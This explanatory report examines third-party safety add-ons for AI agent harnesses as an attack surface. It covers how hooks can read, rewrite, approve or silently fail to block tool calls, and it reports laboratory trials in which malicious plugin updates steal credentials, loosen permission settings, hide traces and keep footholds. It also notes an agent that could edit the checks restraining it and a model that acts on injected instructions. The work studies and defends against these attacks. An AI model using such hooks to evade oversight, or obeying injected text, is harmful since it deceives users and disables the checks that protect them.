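# Third-party safety add-ons as an attack surface in AI agent plugin ecosystems

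## What safety add-ons are and how they reach an agent

A safety add-on is third-party software that people install to check, restrict, log or audit what an AI agent does. An agent is an AI model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and OpenClaw put agents on ordinary people's computers, and a market for extensions has developed around them, as it did around web browsers. Some of these extensions are marketed as safety tools. To check an agent's actions, an add-on must be able to see them, and often to stop or change them, which gives whoever controls the add-on the same abilities.

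### One tool call, from request to result

When a user asks an agent to clean up a project folder, the model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, which can include a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command. A program called the harness carries out that request. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a model's outputs into operations on a host machine by assembling what the model reads, calling the model, and passing the proposed action to a tool. Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenClaw are all harnesses in this sense.

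The model looks through the folder and proposes to delete an old build directory and its contents. Before anything is deleted, the harness can run a hook, which is a command or function set in advance to run at a particular event. The two most important events here are the moments before and after a tool call. The harness starts the hook by itself, and Li and colleagues point out that the model does not choose or interpret the hook's command and may never observe that it ran.

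Anthropic documents almost exactly this case for Claude Code. In the version current in November 2026, the steps go like this:

1. The model proposes the delete command, and Claude Code triggers its "before tool use" event.
2. Claude Code compares the call with the hook's filters. The hook in the example covers only shell commands, and among those only deletions, so a command that ran the project's tests would not start it.
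3. The filters match. Claude Code starts the hook's script and hands it a description of the call, including the full text of the command.
4. The script finds that the command would delete a whole directory tree, and returns "deny" with a reason.
5. Claude Code blocks the call and shows the reason to the model, which can then try something milder.

"Deny" is one of four possible answers. "Allow" lets the call go ahead, and "ask" makes Claude Code ask the user, with a label showing which plugin or settings file the hook came from. "Defer" pauses the call so that another program can settle it later. If a script returns nothing, the harness's ordinary permission rules apply. If several hooks disagree, "deny" overrides the other answers.

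If the add-on returns "ask" and the user agrees, the command runs. A second hook then receives both the original call and its result. This hook runs too late to save the directory, but it can record what happened and change what the model reads about it.

Other harnesses work similarly, with some differences. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* describes hooks that can block a call, rewrite it or hold it for the user's approval. If nobody approves a held call, it is refused. Codex has the same before and after events, but according to OpenAI's *Hooks*, as of May 2026 it did not yet support "ask". It marked the hook as failed, reported an error and continued the tool call. An add-on that answered "ask" would therefore have held up the deletion in Claude Code but not in Codex.

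### The forms an add-on takes, and where people get it

An add-on is any third-party extension of an agent. A skill consists mainly of written instructions that the model reads when they seem relevant, often with a few scripts. A tool server is a separate program that offers the model extra tools, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. A library is code that developers build into their own agents. A plugin is a package that can hold several of these. Anthropic defines a Claude Code plugin as a directory of skills, hooks, MCP servers and other components that load as one unit.

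The difference between a skill and a hook matters a great deal for safety. A skill that tells the model to check every deletion works only to the extent that the model follows it, whereas a hook runs whenever its event occurs, regardless of what the model decides. Most of the serious products use hooks for this reason.

People get add-ons from registries, which are public stores such as ClawHub (for OpenClaw), npm (for JavaScript packages) and PyPI (for Python packages). An add-on's publisher is the person or organisation whose account can release versions of it. Claude Code's equivalent of a registry is a "marketplace", which lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic describes it as "a catalog, not a hosted store". Anthropic runs official and community marketplaces, and every other marketplace counts as third-party, including one that a colleague sets up. A plugin from any marketplace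 can run code with the user's privileges.

To install a plugin, the user opens its details pane, chooses which projects should have it and confirms. Anthropic advises reading the pane first because it can list the hooks and servers that the plugin will add. For a local or custom marketplace, the pane may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation, so this information may be missing for the sources the user knows least. Claude Code also installs any other plugins that the plugin depends on. Plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces update automatically, but the user has to turn on automatic updates for community and third-party marketplaces.

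A user who finds an add-on in a registry they trust may end up running code from somewhere else. The ClawGuard skill on ClawHub is a set of instructions for installing a plugin from npm, and that plugin checks the agent's tool calls (ClawHub's *ClawGuard*). Knox, a security plugin for Claude Code, also has a ClawHub page, but the instructions in ClawHub's *Knox • Security Plugin* send the user to a marketplace run by a company called Qoris.

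### What is on offer

Safety add-ons fall roughly into five kinds, and many products fit more than one. Most of the descriptions below are vendors' claims about what their own products should do.

Local policy checkers, such as APort, compare each tool call with written rules on the user's own machine. In *Pre-Action Authorization*, Uchibeke claims that APort checks every call in about 40 milliseconds without an outside service, blocks more than 40 attack patterns by default, and produces a receipt for each decision. The post includes no tests of these numbers.

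Remote classification services evaluate an agent's activity on someone else's servers. According to Strands Agents' *Datadog AI Guard*, the monitoring company Datadog's service "inspects, blocks, and governs AI behavior in real time". Its plugin for the Strands Agents framework sends Datadog the user's prompts, the model's replies, pending tool calls and their results. If the service is unreachable, the agent keeps running and the plugin records the failure in a low-level log, so a user who sees no warnings can't easily tell whether the service found no problems or failed to respond.

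Skill scanners examine other add-ons before the user installs them. A popular example is Skill Vetter, described on its ClawHub page, *Skill Vetter*, as "Security-first skill vetting for AI agents". It contains no program code, only a checklist and some queries for the model to work through. ClawHub warns in its own assessment on the page that the checklist may miss well-hidden or time-delayed malicious code. The page shows what appear to be about 203,000 downloads but only about 3,900 current installations, which is a reason not to treat download counts as numbers of users.

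Audit loggers keep a record of what the agent did. In Cisco's DefenseClaw, a plugin inside OpenClaw passes requests to a separate program called the gateway. Cisco says this one program evaluates the policy, returns the verdict and writes the audit record. According to ClawHub's *DefenseClaw Security*, the plugin also reroutes the agent's traffic with its model provider through a Cisco-designed proxy for inspection.

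Guardrail libraries provide checks for developers building agents. Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit in April 2026 and describes it as a layer between an agent's MCP client and the tool servers it connects to. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*, the toolkit has seven packages across five programming languages, including a policy engine that intercepts every action before execution. The Python package guardrails-ai, which attackers have compromised, is also a guardrail library.

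Smaller publishers also combine these functions. ClawHub's *Policy Layer (CBS) + Security Layers* advertises that it checks each command before it runs, searches for leaked secrets afterwards, and inserts a behaviour score into the model's next prompt.

### Why people install them

The most practical reason to install a safety add-on is fatigue with permission prompts. Harnesses already pause to ask for permission, but the requests become tedious over long unattended jobs, and Insight's *Implementing Hooks* argues that engineers end up clicking "Always allow". Insight sells help with this problem and gives no figures, though the behaviour will be familiar to many users of these tools. A rule that settles routine cases is an attractive alternative to repeated prompts.

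Another reason is prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in an email steers the model as if it were an instruction from the user. Asking the model to be careful is a weak defence because the model itself is under attack. A fixed rule outside the model produces the same result for the same call, whatever the model has read. Organisations also want records, and Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* lists logging every tool call for compliance among the ordinary uses of hooks. Uchibeke expects business customers to ask what stops an agent from reaching their data. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) argues more broadly that frameworks have made it remarkably easy to build agents that trade, make bookings and manage infrastructure, and that somebody has to govern what those agents do.

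Safety add-ons are in demand. The directory page for Anthropic's *Security Guidance*, a plugin that warns about insecure code as the model edits files, shows 241,800 installs. That number measures demand, not how well the plugin works. People who install a guard so that they can stop reading prompts will also look less closely at both the agent and the guard.

### What a name is worth

Publishers choose the names of their add-ons, and words such as "guard", "vetter" and "security" describe a purpose without identifying the publisher. The ClawGuard skill that leads to an npm plugin shares its name with an unrelated skill from an account called tonyjb, a scanner that also plants a decoy file of fake credentials (ClawHub's *ClawGuard*). Two publishers also use the name Skill Vetter: ClawSec's *Most Downloaded AI Agent Skills* (2026) ranks the skill from the account spclaudehome third, while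 Claude Marketplaces' *Skill Vetter* belongs to a publisher called useai-pro. Nothing suggests that any of these four is malicious, but a user who hears only the name "ClawGuard" or "Skill Vetter" can't tell which publisher to trust.

Claude Code accepts the names of Anthropic's official and community marketplaces only from Anthropic's own GitHub repositories. This authenticates those marketplaces, but third-party marketplaces can still give their plugins any name they like.

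Legitimate safety tools can look dangerous too, so users cannot simply avoid whatever looks dangerous. ClawHub marked *DCG Guard*, a small add-on that blocks destructive commands, for review because of its "sensitive or high-impact capabilities", which a command blocker could hardly work without. The page for ClawGuard, which plants decoys, carries a reasonable warning from an automated NVIDIA scanner that a file of fake credentials, though a reasonable defense, could serve as cover for stealing real ones.

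### Four routes to harm

Safety add-ons can cause harm by four routes, which differ in who acts and at what point.

An add-on is *malicious from the start* if its publisher puts harmful code or instructions into the first release. The publisher uses the promise of safety to get people to install it. In principle, someone who read the add-on carefully enough could find the problem before installing it.

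An add-on is *hijacked* when an outsider takes over the publisher's account or the source repository and releases a harmful version under a name that users already trust. The publisher is a victim too. Even a careful review of the earlier version would not have revealed a problem, because that version was harmless.

An add-on is *changed by its owner* when the rightful publisher alters what it does, or sells it to someone who will. The release comes from the proper account with the proper credentials, so checking the publisher's identity won't detect the change. Li and colleagues study a borderline case in which an attacker publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it, and later adds a hostile hook in an update under the same name. Although the attacker intended harm from the start, it makes more sense to classify such a case by what the first release contained than by the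 publisher's intent, since a reviewer can only inspect the release.

The remaining route is the *honest but defective* add-on, which fails without anyone intending harm. Anthropic's documentation of hooks describes many ways this can happen. If the configuration has a mistyped path, the hook never runs, and by default Claude Code shows an error notice and lets the call proceed. A rule on file edits that looks for folder names written with forward slashes never matches on Windows, where the paths arrive with backslashes, so the edit goes through. The fault can also lie in the harness. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-53845* (2026) records a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.6 that let some skill commands skip the before-call hooks, along with any auditing or policy that depended on them. The flaw was rated low severity, but even a correctly working add-on that relied on such a hook gave no protection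 on that path.

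## What a safety add-on can see, change and block

The damage a hijacked or defective add-on can do depends on the powers the harness gives it. Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenClaw document those powers in detail. All three use the term "hook", but the powers differ between their harnesses. Claude Code lets a hook approve an action on the user's behalf. OpenClaw's before-call hook can't do that, but OpenClaw runs the add-on's code inside its own process.

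### What a hook receives

A hook that judges whether a deletion is safe needs only the command and perhaps the folder in which it will run, but Claude Code supplies much more. According to Anthropic, a hook also gets the path of the file that holds the conversation so far, and a hook running as a local program can open that file. The program also inherits Claude Code's environment variables, which on a developer's machine often include passwords and access keys for other services. Claude Code removes a few telemetry variables by default and removes others only if someone turns on a setting. A hook that runs after a tool call also gets the result, so an add-on that watches file reads receives the contents of the files.

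Codex passes on much the same information. OpenAI says this includes the tool, its input, the working directory, the model in use and the path to the conversation file, if there is one.

OpenClaw requires no grant for its before-call hook, which receives the tool's name, its parameters and some context. That context can include who sent the message that started the run. A third-party plugin needs a grant called conversation access to read the user's prompts, the conversation history or the model's final answer. Without that grant, the plugin can still use the before-call hook to see each command, and each message the agent sends through a tool. According to OpenClaw's *Plugin hooks*, the grants are "not a sandbox", and some hooks they don't cover can still see message data.

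The table compares the three harnesses, as of November 2026 for Claude Code, May 2026 for Codex CLI and December 2026 for OpenClaw.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenClaw |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| What a hook receives before a call | Tool, full input, path of the conversation file, environment variables | Tool, full input, path of the conversation file | Tool, parameters, session details; conversation only with a further grant |
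| Can it rewrite the call? | Yes, the whole input | Yes, for supported tools, if it also answers "allow" | Yes, except for Codex's own tools when OpenClaw runs Codex |
| What it can do about the result | Replace what the model reads | Return an objection | Rewrite the result before OpenClaw stores it |
| Can it approve for the user? | Yes, and it can add permission rules | Yes, one request at a time | No; it can block, or ask the user |
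| Whose privileges it has | The user's | Those of the Codex process | Those of OpenClaw's main process |
| What happens if it fails | The call continues by default | The call continues after an unsupported answer | OpenClaw blocks the call |

### Rewriting and approving

A hook can rewrite a call for a legitimate reason, such as removing a password from a request before it leaves the machine, but a malicious hook could replace a harmless command with a different one. Claude Code limits this by applying the user's permission rules to the rewritten input, so a rule that forbids a command still applies if a hook substitutes that command. OpenClaw fixes the parameters when a plugin asks for approval, so a plugin that runs later can block the call but can't alter what the user is approving.

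In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews actions so that the user doesn't have to. It reviews the input the model wrote, before any hook has changed it, so Claude Code can refuse a call that a hook changed afterwards. Shell commands and file edits are the calls where a substitution would do the most harm, but Anthropic describes an exception for them. In terminal and VS Code sessions connected directly to its service, a hook that runs as a local command, including one from a plugin, can usually change these calls without this refusal.

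Hooks can also change what people and models believe has happened. An after-call hook in Claude Code can change the result that the model reads. The telemetry keeps the original, so an organisation that collects telemetry could in principle spot the difference. Another type of hook can replace the model's words on the user's screen, while the stored conversation keeps the original. An add-on with both hooks could control what the model learns about the computer and what the user sees of the model's reply. It could also add text to the model's context that never appears as a chat message, although Anthropic notes that text phrased like a system command can trigger the model's defences against prompt injection.

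A safety add-on can approve actions as well as block them. When Claude Code is about to show a permission prompt, an add-on's hook can answer it for the user. The hook can also attach new permission rules to its answer and have Claude Code save them to a settings file. Saved rules outlast the session and presumably the add-on too, since uninstalling a plugin doesn't obviously undo settings changes made in the user's name. However, a rule that denies an action still overrides the hook's approval, and a hook can't switch on the mode that bypasses permission checks unless the user made that mode available at launch.

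Codex also lets a hook approve a request but rejects any attempt to change the rules at the same time. OpenClaw is the strictest of the three on this point because its own sandbox and approval policies still apply whatever a before-call hook returns.

### What happens when the check fails

A crashed hook returns no decision, so the harness determines whether the call proceeds. Claude Code normally lets it continue to the ordinary permission checks. Most hooks have a default time limit of ten minutes, so a hook that hangs can delay a call for that long and then fail to stop it. Since version 2.1.295, the person configuring a hook can set Claude Code to block the action if the hook fails. This option covers hooks that run a command or contact a web address, but it has no effect on commands running in the background. By default, a script that prints nothing and exits with code 1, the conventional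 Unix signal for failure, does not block the call. The script has to exit with code 2 to block it.

OpenClaw has the opposite default for tool calls. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, a before-call hook has 15 seconds, and an error or a timeout blocks the call. OpenClaw also blocks the call if the hook has asked for the user's approval and no connected app or screen can show the request. When a hook that filters outgoing messages fails, however, OpenClaw by default logs the failure, skips the hook and continues. If an add-on both blocks dangerous commands and removes secrets from messages, a failure in its message filter could therefore let secrets out, even though a failure in its command check would block the command. After a timeout, OpenClaw stops waiting, but the add-on's code can keep running and continue an upload it has already begun.

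If a Codex hook crashes, the call may well continue, as it does after an unsupported answer such as "ask". Anyone planning to rely on a Codex hook should test this first.

An add-on can also accidentally override the harness's default. Interven, which sells a scanning service for agents, has an OpenClaw plugin that sends the contents of tool calls to a remote scanner. If a scan times out, the plugin by default doesn't block the call. OpenClaw's safe default gives no protection here, because as far as OpenClaw can detect, the hook ran normally and didn't block the call. The plugin in cdot65's *Hook Lifecycle (v2.1.0)*, which also uses an outside scanning service, blocks on scan errors by default. Both choices are defensible. Interven's documentation calls its default "UX-friendly", and if a guard blocks on every error, an outage at the scanning company stops all of its customers' agents. But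 two add-ons with nearly identical descriptions can behave in opposite ways when the scanner goes down, and a user would have to read a configuration table to find out.

### Four places to put the check

Safety add-ons put their checks in one of four places: instructions in a skill, code inside the harness, a separate program on the same computer, or a remote gateway on the publisher's servers. The location determines what a hostile publisher gains.

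Instructions are the least reliable way for a hostile publisher to control an agent. The model may ignore them, the user's permission prompts still apply, and anyone can read the text. They can still do harm, because a model that follows them can use all of the agent's tools. In Claude Code, a skill that looks like a checklist can also run code, because a skill can declare hooks in its header. Once the user or the model invokes the skill, Claude Code keeps running those hooks for the rest of the session.

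A safety add-on has the most power when its code runs inside the harness. OpenClaw's native plugins run inside its main program, the Gateway. Claude Code's equivalent is "mods", plugins whose functions it calls within its own process. Code that shares a process generally shares its memory, so a malicious plugin could read credentials that the harness holds or interfere with the harness's other checks, including those of a rival safety add-on. OpenClaw's permission grants determine which events a plugin may subscribe to, but they don't confine its code once it is running. Even a plugin that isn't malicious can cause trouble, because OpenClaw's time limits can't interrupt code that never pauses.

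Most Claude Code and Codex hooks run as separate local programs. This makes the harness's memory safer, but the programs normally run under the user's own account. Anthropic warns that command hooks "can modify, delete, or access any files your user account can access", and *Async Hooks and MCP Tool Hooks in Codex CLI v0.148.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex hooks have the permissions of the Codex process. Permission prompts apply to actions the model requests, so a hostile hook can read private files and contact a server without triggering one.

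With a remote gateway, the publisher may not need to run any code on the user's machine, because Claude Code can send each event straight to a web address and read the decision in the reply. The publisher then can't browse the user's disk, and the message contains the path of the conversation file but not the file itself. However, the publisher receives a copy of every tool call the hook covers, as it happens. When an agent writes a contract, the call contains the text of the contract. When it queries a customer database, the before-call message contains the query, and the after-call message contains the customers' details, if the gateway receives those messages too. A gateway with a thousand customers collects all this data in one place, which makes it worth attacking even if its owner is honest.

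The remote gateway's replies use the same format as a local hook's, so the gateway can also approve and rewrite calls. The publisher can change the gateway's behaviour at any time without releasing a new version. For example, it could treat one customer differently for an afternoon, and a review of the software on that customer's machine would show no change. Pinning, which keeps an installation on one exact reviewed version, applies only to the local software.

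Products often combine these positions. Interven's plugin, for example, runs inside OpenClaw and sends data to a remote scanner, so its users depend on the safety of both the plugin and the service.

### What a trustworthy check would need

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. For the monitor to be trustworthy, the system must always invoke it, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

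Hooks help with the first requirement because the model can't skip them, but their coverage has gaps. OpenAI describes Codex's before-call hook as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary" because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. As of May 2026, the hook missed web searches and some shell commands. In Claude Code, mentioning a file with @ adds its contents to the prompt without a tool call, so a before-call hook that guards file reads doesn't run. On Windows, a hook that covers only the Bash tool misses commands the agent runs through PowerShell. OpenClaw doesn't promise that every kind of agent it can run will trigger every hook. Anthropic calls one of its hook filters "best-effort" and recommends the built-in permission system for hard rules.

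Tampering is a harder problem because a hook's script and settings are usually ordinary files that belong to the user, and the agent acts through the user's account. Unless something else protects those files, a misbehaving agent may be able to edit the script meant to restrain it. Claude Code normally picks up edits to hook settings automatically, and a user can turn off all ordinary hooks with one setting. Ordinary users can't disable hooks that an administrator installs through managed settings.

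Codex adds a review step in which the user must inspect and trust a plugin's hook before it can run. Codex then stores a hash, a short digital fingerprint, so that it can detect later changes. Sources disagree about what the hash covers. Datadog Security Labs, which tested version 0.143.0, found that the user reviews the exact hook definition but not the contents of the files it refers to. Vaughan, writing about version 0.148.0, reports that a change to the script also triggers a new review. Codex may have changed between the two versions, but OpenAI's reference describes trusting the "exact hook definition", which fits Datadog's account better. Until someone tests a current version, it is prudent to assume that the script can change without a new review. An update could then replace everything the hook does, and Codex would still run it as long as the line that starts the script stayed the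 same.

Logs can also be vulnerable to tampering. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined OpenClaw's source code from March 2026 and found that OpenClaw kept its audit log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. A safety add-on that writes its log to the same disk and under the same account as the agent has the same weakness.

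A short script that blocks three kinds of deletion might meet the third requirement, being small enough to verify. Most commercial add-ons are not small enough, because they come with dependencies and some use a language model to reach the verdict. Nobody can check every input to a model with billions of parameters, and a customer can't inspect the software behind a remote gateway. The harness is also part of the check, because it must start the hook and act on the result. Anderson's monitor belonged to the system's owner, but the publisher of a third-party add-on can usually replace it with an update, and so would remain in control even if the installation were tamper-proof.

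### When a guard counts as malicious

Ge offers a formal definition of a malicious plugin that works well for ordinary add-ons. A plugin declares a set of permissions, P. When it runs, it performs a set of operations, B, and each operation o requires certain permissions, π(o). The plugin is malicious if the permissions that its operations require, taken together, go beyond those it declared:

⋃ π(o) ⊄ P, for all operations o in B

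The definition also requires the plugin to do its advertised job, so that the agent can't tell it from a harmless one. Suppose a weather plugin declares that it needs to contact a weather service but then reads the user's password file. Reading files isn't in P, so the plugin fails the test. A monitoring tool could in principle detect this without information about the plugin's purpose.

The test is much less useful for safety add-ons. A legitimate one may need to read every tool call, open files to check their contents, contact a scanning service and block or change the agent's actions, so its P is very large. If the publisher sends a copy of the user's documents to a buyer, the add-on is still reading files and contacting a server, both of which it declared. If P contains every permission, the left side of the formula can never exceed it, and the test counts no behaviour as malicious.

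Unlike a weather plugin, a safety add-on can do harm by doing nothing. Suppose its publisher programs it to overlook one particular kind of transfer. When such a transfer occurs, the add-on performs no operation, so it stays within its permissions. That inaction may be the whole attack, and no list of permissions would reveal it.

Even for ordinary plugins, someone has to check the declared permissions against what the plugin does. Ge found that the permissions of ClawHub's skills were self-declared and that no independent mechanism checked them at run time. OpenClaw's sandbox, which could have limited the damage, was off by default in the version Ge examined. Users can at least see from a broad declaration how much trust the publisher is asking for, but they can't judge from it whether the publisher deserves that trust.

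### The measured benefit

Installing guards is still reasonable, because checks on tool calls do catch attacks, and Ge has measured how many. The design places a separate model, the judge, between the agent and its tools. The judge receives the user's original task and the proposed tool call, and returns either "allow" or "block". If the user asked for a summary of a report and the agent proposes to send a file to an unknown address, the judge should block the call because it doesn't fit the task.

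Ge tested this on 1,081 sample tool calls in Chinese and machine-translated English. Five language models acting as judges caught 93.0% to 98.5% of the malicious calls that came from prompt injection or from poisoned documents in the agent's knowledge base. Simpler text classifiers caught fewer than 10%. Calls from malicious plugins were harder to catch, and the judges with a reasonable balance between missed attacks and false alarms caught 75% to 94% of them. On InjecAgent, an outside set of attacks, two of the judges caught 99% and 100%, which suggests that the results don't depend entirely on Ge's own examples.

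False alarms are the main drawback. The most accurate single model that could run locally caught about 98% of malicious calls but also blocked roughly 10% to 20% of harmless ones. Ge reduced false alarms by using two judges in sequence. One pair, a small local model followed by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, caught 91.9% to 92.6% of malicious calls and wrongly blocked 1.9% to 6.7% of harmless ones. A pair that ran entirely on local machines caught 94.7% to 95.6% but wrongly blocked 6.0% to 9.7%. The local pair also avoided sending copies of calls to an outside service.

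Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tool calls were malicious, the pair with GPT-4o-mini would stop about 93 malicious calls and about 188 harmless ones at the better end of its range on both measures. At the worse end, it would stop 92 malicious calls and 663 harmless ones. Ge reports that when 1% of calls are attacks, only 22.7% of the blocks by the best single local judge would be correct, which means more than three false alarms for every real one. Attacks are surely rarer than that for most users, so an even smaller share of blocks would be correct. After fifty false alarms in a row, a user is likely to approve the next request without reading it or to uninstall the guard.

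The checks also take time. Ge's complete system combined the judge with a sandbox, access tokens and an audit log. In a test of 100 calls, the median delay was about 980 milliseconds, nearly all of it from the judge. The system caught 96% of the malicious calls.

These figures are probably an upper bound on the benefit a user would get. Ge's attacker knew nothing about the judge and didn't adapt to it, while a real attacker can install a popular guard and practise against it. Some of the malicious calls caught in a benchmark would also have caused no loss, because they would have failed anyway or the harness's own permission prompt would have stopped them. But the benefit is large enough that refusing all guards would mean giving up useful protection.

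### A break-even rule

Whether to install a guard then depends on two expected losses. Let p be the chance that the agent takes a seriously harmful action in a given year, L the cost of such an action, and r the share of those actions that the guard would prevent. Let q be the yearly chance that the add-on itself is compromised, and M the cost of that. Installing it pays only if

r · p · L > q · M

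The numbers in this example are invented to show how the rule works. Suppose p is 2%, L is $50,000 and r is 60%. The guard then prevents an expected loss of 0.60 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $600 a year. If a compromise would cost $200,000 because the add-on can see everything the agent does, the guard is worth installing only if q is below $600 ÷ $200,000, or 0.3% a year. That limit, about one in 333, is fairly demanding for software from a small publisher.

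The limit changes in proportion to the other numbers. If the agent works in a locked-down test environment and p is 0.2%, the limit falls to 0.03%. If the add-on has fewer powers, so that a compromise would cost $20,000, the limit rises to 3%. The choice among the four positions therefore matters as much as the guard's accuracy. Cutting M by a factor of ten raises the limit more than increasing r from 60% to 100% does.

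The calculation should also include false alarms and subscription fees. If they cost $400 a year in lost time and money, the net benefit drops from $600 to $200 and the limit from 0.3% to 0.1%.

The yearly chance that the agent attempts something harmful, p, may also rise once the guard is in place and the user stops reading permission prompts. Suppose it rises from 2% to 4%. The expected loss without the guard was $1,000 a year. The guard still lets 40% of attempts through, so the expected loss with it is $800, a benefit of $200 before any fees or false alarms. If p rises to 5%, the benefit is zero, and the guard isn't worth having even if its publisher could never be compromised.

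A further risk for large organisations is that a hijacked add-on can reach every machine that installs the update, while harmful actions by agents mostly happen one at a time. With the original invented numbers, an organisation with 500 machines would expect ten harmful actions a year, at a total cost of $500,000. The guard would prevent six of them, saving $300,000. At the break-even limit, the expected loss from a compromise is also $300,000 a year, but it comes from a 0.3% chance of losing $100 million at once. A company that could absorb six ordinary accidents but not that single loss should require a q well below the break-even limit.

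## Laboratory tests of malicious hooks and plugin updates

The break-even rule depends on q, the yearly chance that someone turns a safety add-on against its users. That chance depends on how often anyone attacks an add-on and how often the attack works once it has reached a user's machine. Laboratory tests can measure only the second. In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported using their own tool, HookPry, to run 1,000 trial attacks on seven harnesses.

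### An update that adds a hook

HookPry assumes the attacker publishes a plugin and has no other access. The publisher writes the plugin's name and description, releases its versions and controls the file that declares its hooks. The attack doesn't involve injecting text into the model's input, exploiting a bug in the harness or forcing anyone to install the plugin.

In the borderline case mentioned earlier, an update adds a hostile hook to a harmless plugin. The hook ties a command the attacker chose to an ordinary event, such as the start of a session or a tool call, and the harness runs the command the next time that event occurs. The model does not decide whether to run it, and the user, who approved the plugin at installation, sees no new prompt. In one trial, Claude Code loaded three newly added hooks after an update without asking the user to confirm any of them.

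Most software can change its behaviour in an update, so a harness maker could reply that this is how plugins work. Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin gets whatever its repository holds at that moment. Li and colleagues argue that trusting a plugin is not the same as giving informed approval to a command that its publisher adds later. Their argument is most convincing for a plugin that began as written instructions, which the model could ignore, and later added a hook, which the harness always runs. It is weaker for a safety add-on, because users expect it to run code around every tool call from the start.

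### How the trials worked

Li and colleagues wrote 40 attack cases with ten aims: to collect credentials, copy out other data, alter source code, alter the results that the model reads, change the harness's own permission settings, use the machine's computing power, open a channel for remote control, keep a foothold for later sessions, hide traces from the developer, and spread to neighbouring projects.

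HookPry translated every case into each harness's format and ran the harnesses with five model services (GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the Chinese models GLM-4.7-Flash, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro), although not every service with every harness. It ran 40 cases in each of the 25 combinations, for a total of 1,000 runs.

Each run took place in a disposable environment with made-up files and credentials. A separate program then checked for effects that the researchers had specified in advance, and a run counted as a success only if all of them had occurred. This standard is stricter than counting the hooks that started or the commands that ran, which makes the results more believable.

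Of the 1,000 runs, 770 (77.0%) succeeded, 34 partly succeeded and 196 failed. The table gives the results by harness. The run counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Harness | Successful runs | Success rate | Collecting credentials | Remote control | Keeping a foothold |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hermes | 111 of 120 | 92.5% | 95.2% | 66.7% | 91.7% |
| WorkBuddy | 109 of 120 | 90.8% | 90.5% | 66.7% | 100% |
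| OpenCode | 145 of 160 | 90.6% | 96.4% | 62.5% | 100% |
| OpenClaw | 131 of 160 | 81.9% | 100% | 50.0% | 6.2% |
| OpenHarness | 86 of 120 | 71.7% | 81.0% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
| Codex CLI | 104 of 160 | 65.0% | 71.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 84 of 160 | 52.5% | 60.7% | 12.5% | 6.2% |

Li and colleagues attribute the weak results for remote control and footholds to network rules, file restrictions and isolation. Remote control needs a network connection, and a foothold needs lasting changes to files. Attacks that needed only a hook's normal access usually worked. Attacks on the harness's own permission settings succeeded in 93.5% of runs, averaged across harnesses. This is a problem for anyone who relies on several layers of protection, because a hook that can loosen those settings can weaken the next layer as well.

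The evaluation also recorded no run in which a harness explicitly blocked the attack. Restrictions did prevent harm in some of the 196 failures, however, because a run counted as a failure, not a block, if a network rule quietly stopped a connection.

Restrictions may not explain most of the failures, though. Hooks fired in only about 82% of runs. If a success required the hook to fire, then the hook never started in roughly 180 of the 230 runs that fell short. Restrictions may have blocked some of those hooks, but in other runs the triggering event may never have happened. A few of the detailed figures are also inconsistent. On Hermes, remote-control attacks succeeded in 66.7% of runs, but the paper reports that the attack mechanism started in only 50.0%. These inconsistencies don't change the broad pattern, but individual cells in the table, each based on 12 to 28 runs, deserve little weight.

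Claude Code had the lowest average attack success rate, but a real attacker would choose the aims that work rather than spread the effort evenly over all ten. Attempts to alter source code succeeded in only 6.2% of Claude Code runs, which pulled the average down, while attempts to copy out data other than credentials succeeded in 87.5%. Codex normally asks the user to trust a plugin's hook before it can run, and Li and colleagues name hook authorisation among the conditions on which the attack's effect depends. Their 65.0% figure for Codex presumably measures success after the user has agreed.

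### How much the model matters

Changing the model made little difference in some harnesses. The success rate on Codex CLI was the same with every model, and the standard deviation between models was 1.1 percentage points on OpenClaw and 2.5 on Claude Code. It was higher on other harnesses, reaching 9.6 points on OpenHarness, where the success rate was 62.5% with GitHub Copilot and 85.0% with Kimi-K2.6. The model can affect whether an event happens, since a hook tied to file edits never fires if the model edits no files. Once the event happens, the hook runs without the model's involvement, so training the model to refuse harmful requests can't stop it.

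In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues took 50 targets from MCPTox, a collection of attacks that hide malicious instructions in tool descriptions. For each target, they built two hooks in Claude Code, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model. One hook carried out the harmful action itself. The other only inserted the malicious text into the model's context, so the attack worked only if the model acted on it. The direct hooks succeeded in 46 of 50 cases (92%), and the hooks that inserted text succeeded in 28 (56%).

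The model's resistance can explain at most 10 of the 22 failures in the 50 cases that needed its cooperation, although the paper attributes the direct hooks' whole advantage to the model's decision. In 12 of those cases, the hook never started, so the model had nothing to refuse. In the other 38, the model went along 28 times (74%). The direct hooks' advantage is real, but this model resisted the inserted text less than the overall success rate of 56% suggests.

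The 92% success rate came from different attacks and a different model than Claude Code's 52.5% in the main experiment, so the two results don't conflict. The difference shows how much a success rate depends on the attacks a researcher chooses.

### Two fake security tools

Li and colleagues describe two plugins that pose as security tools. They built both themselves, and neither is evidence of a plugin in circulation.

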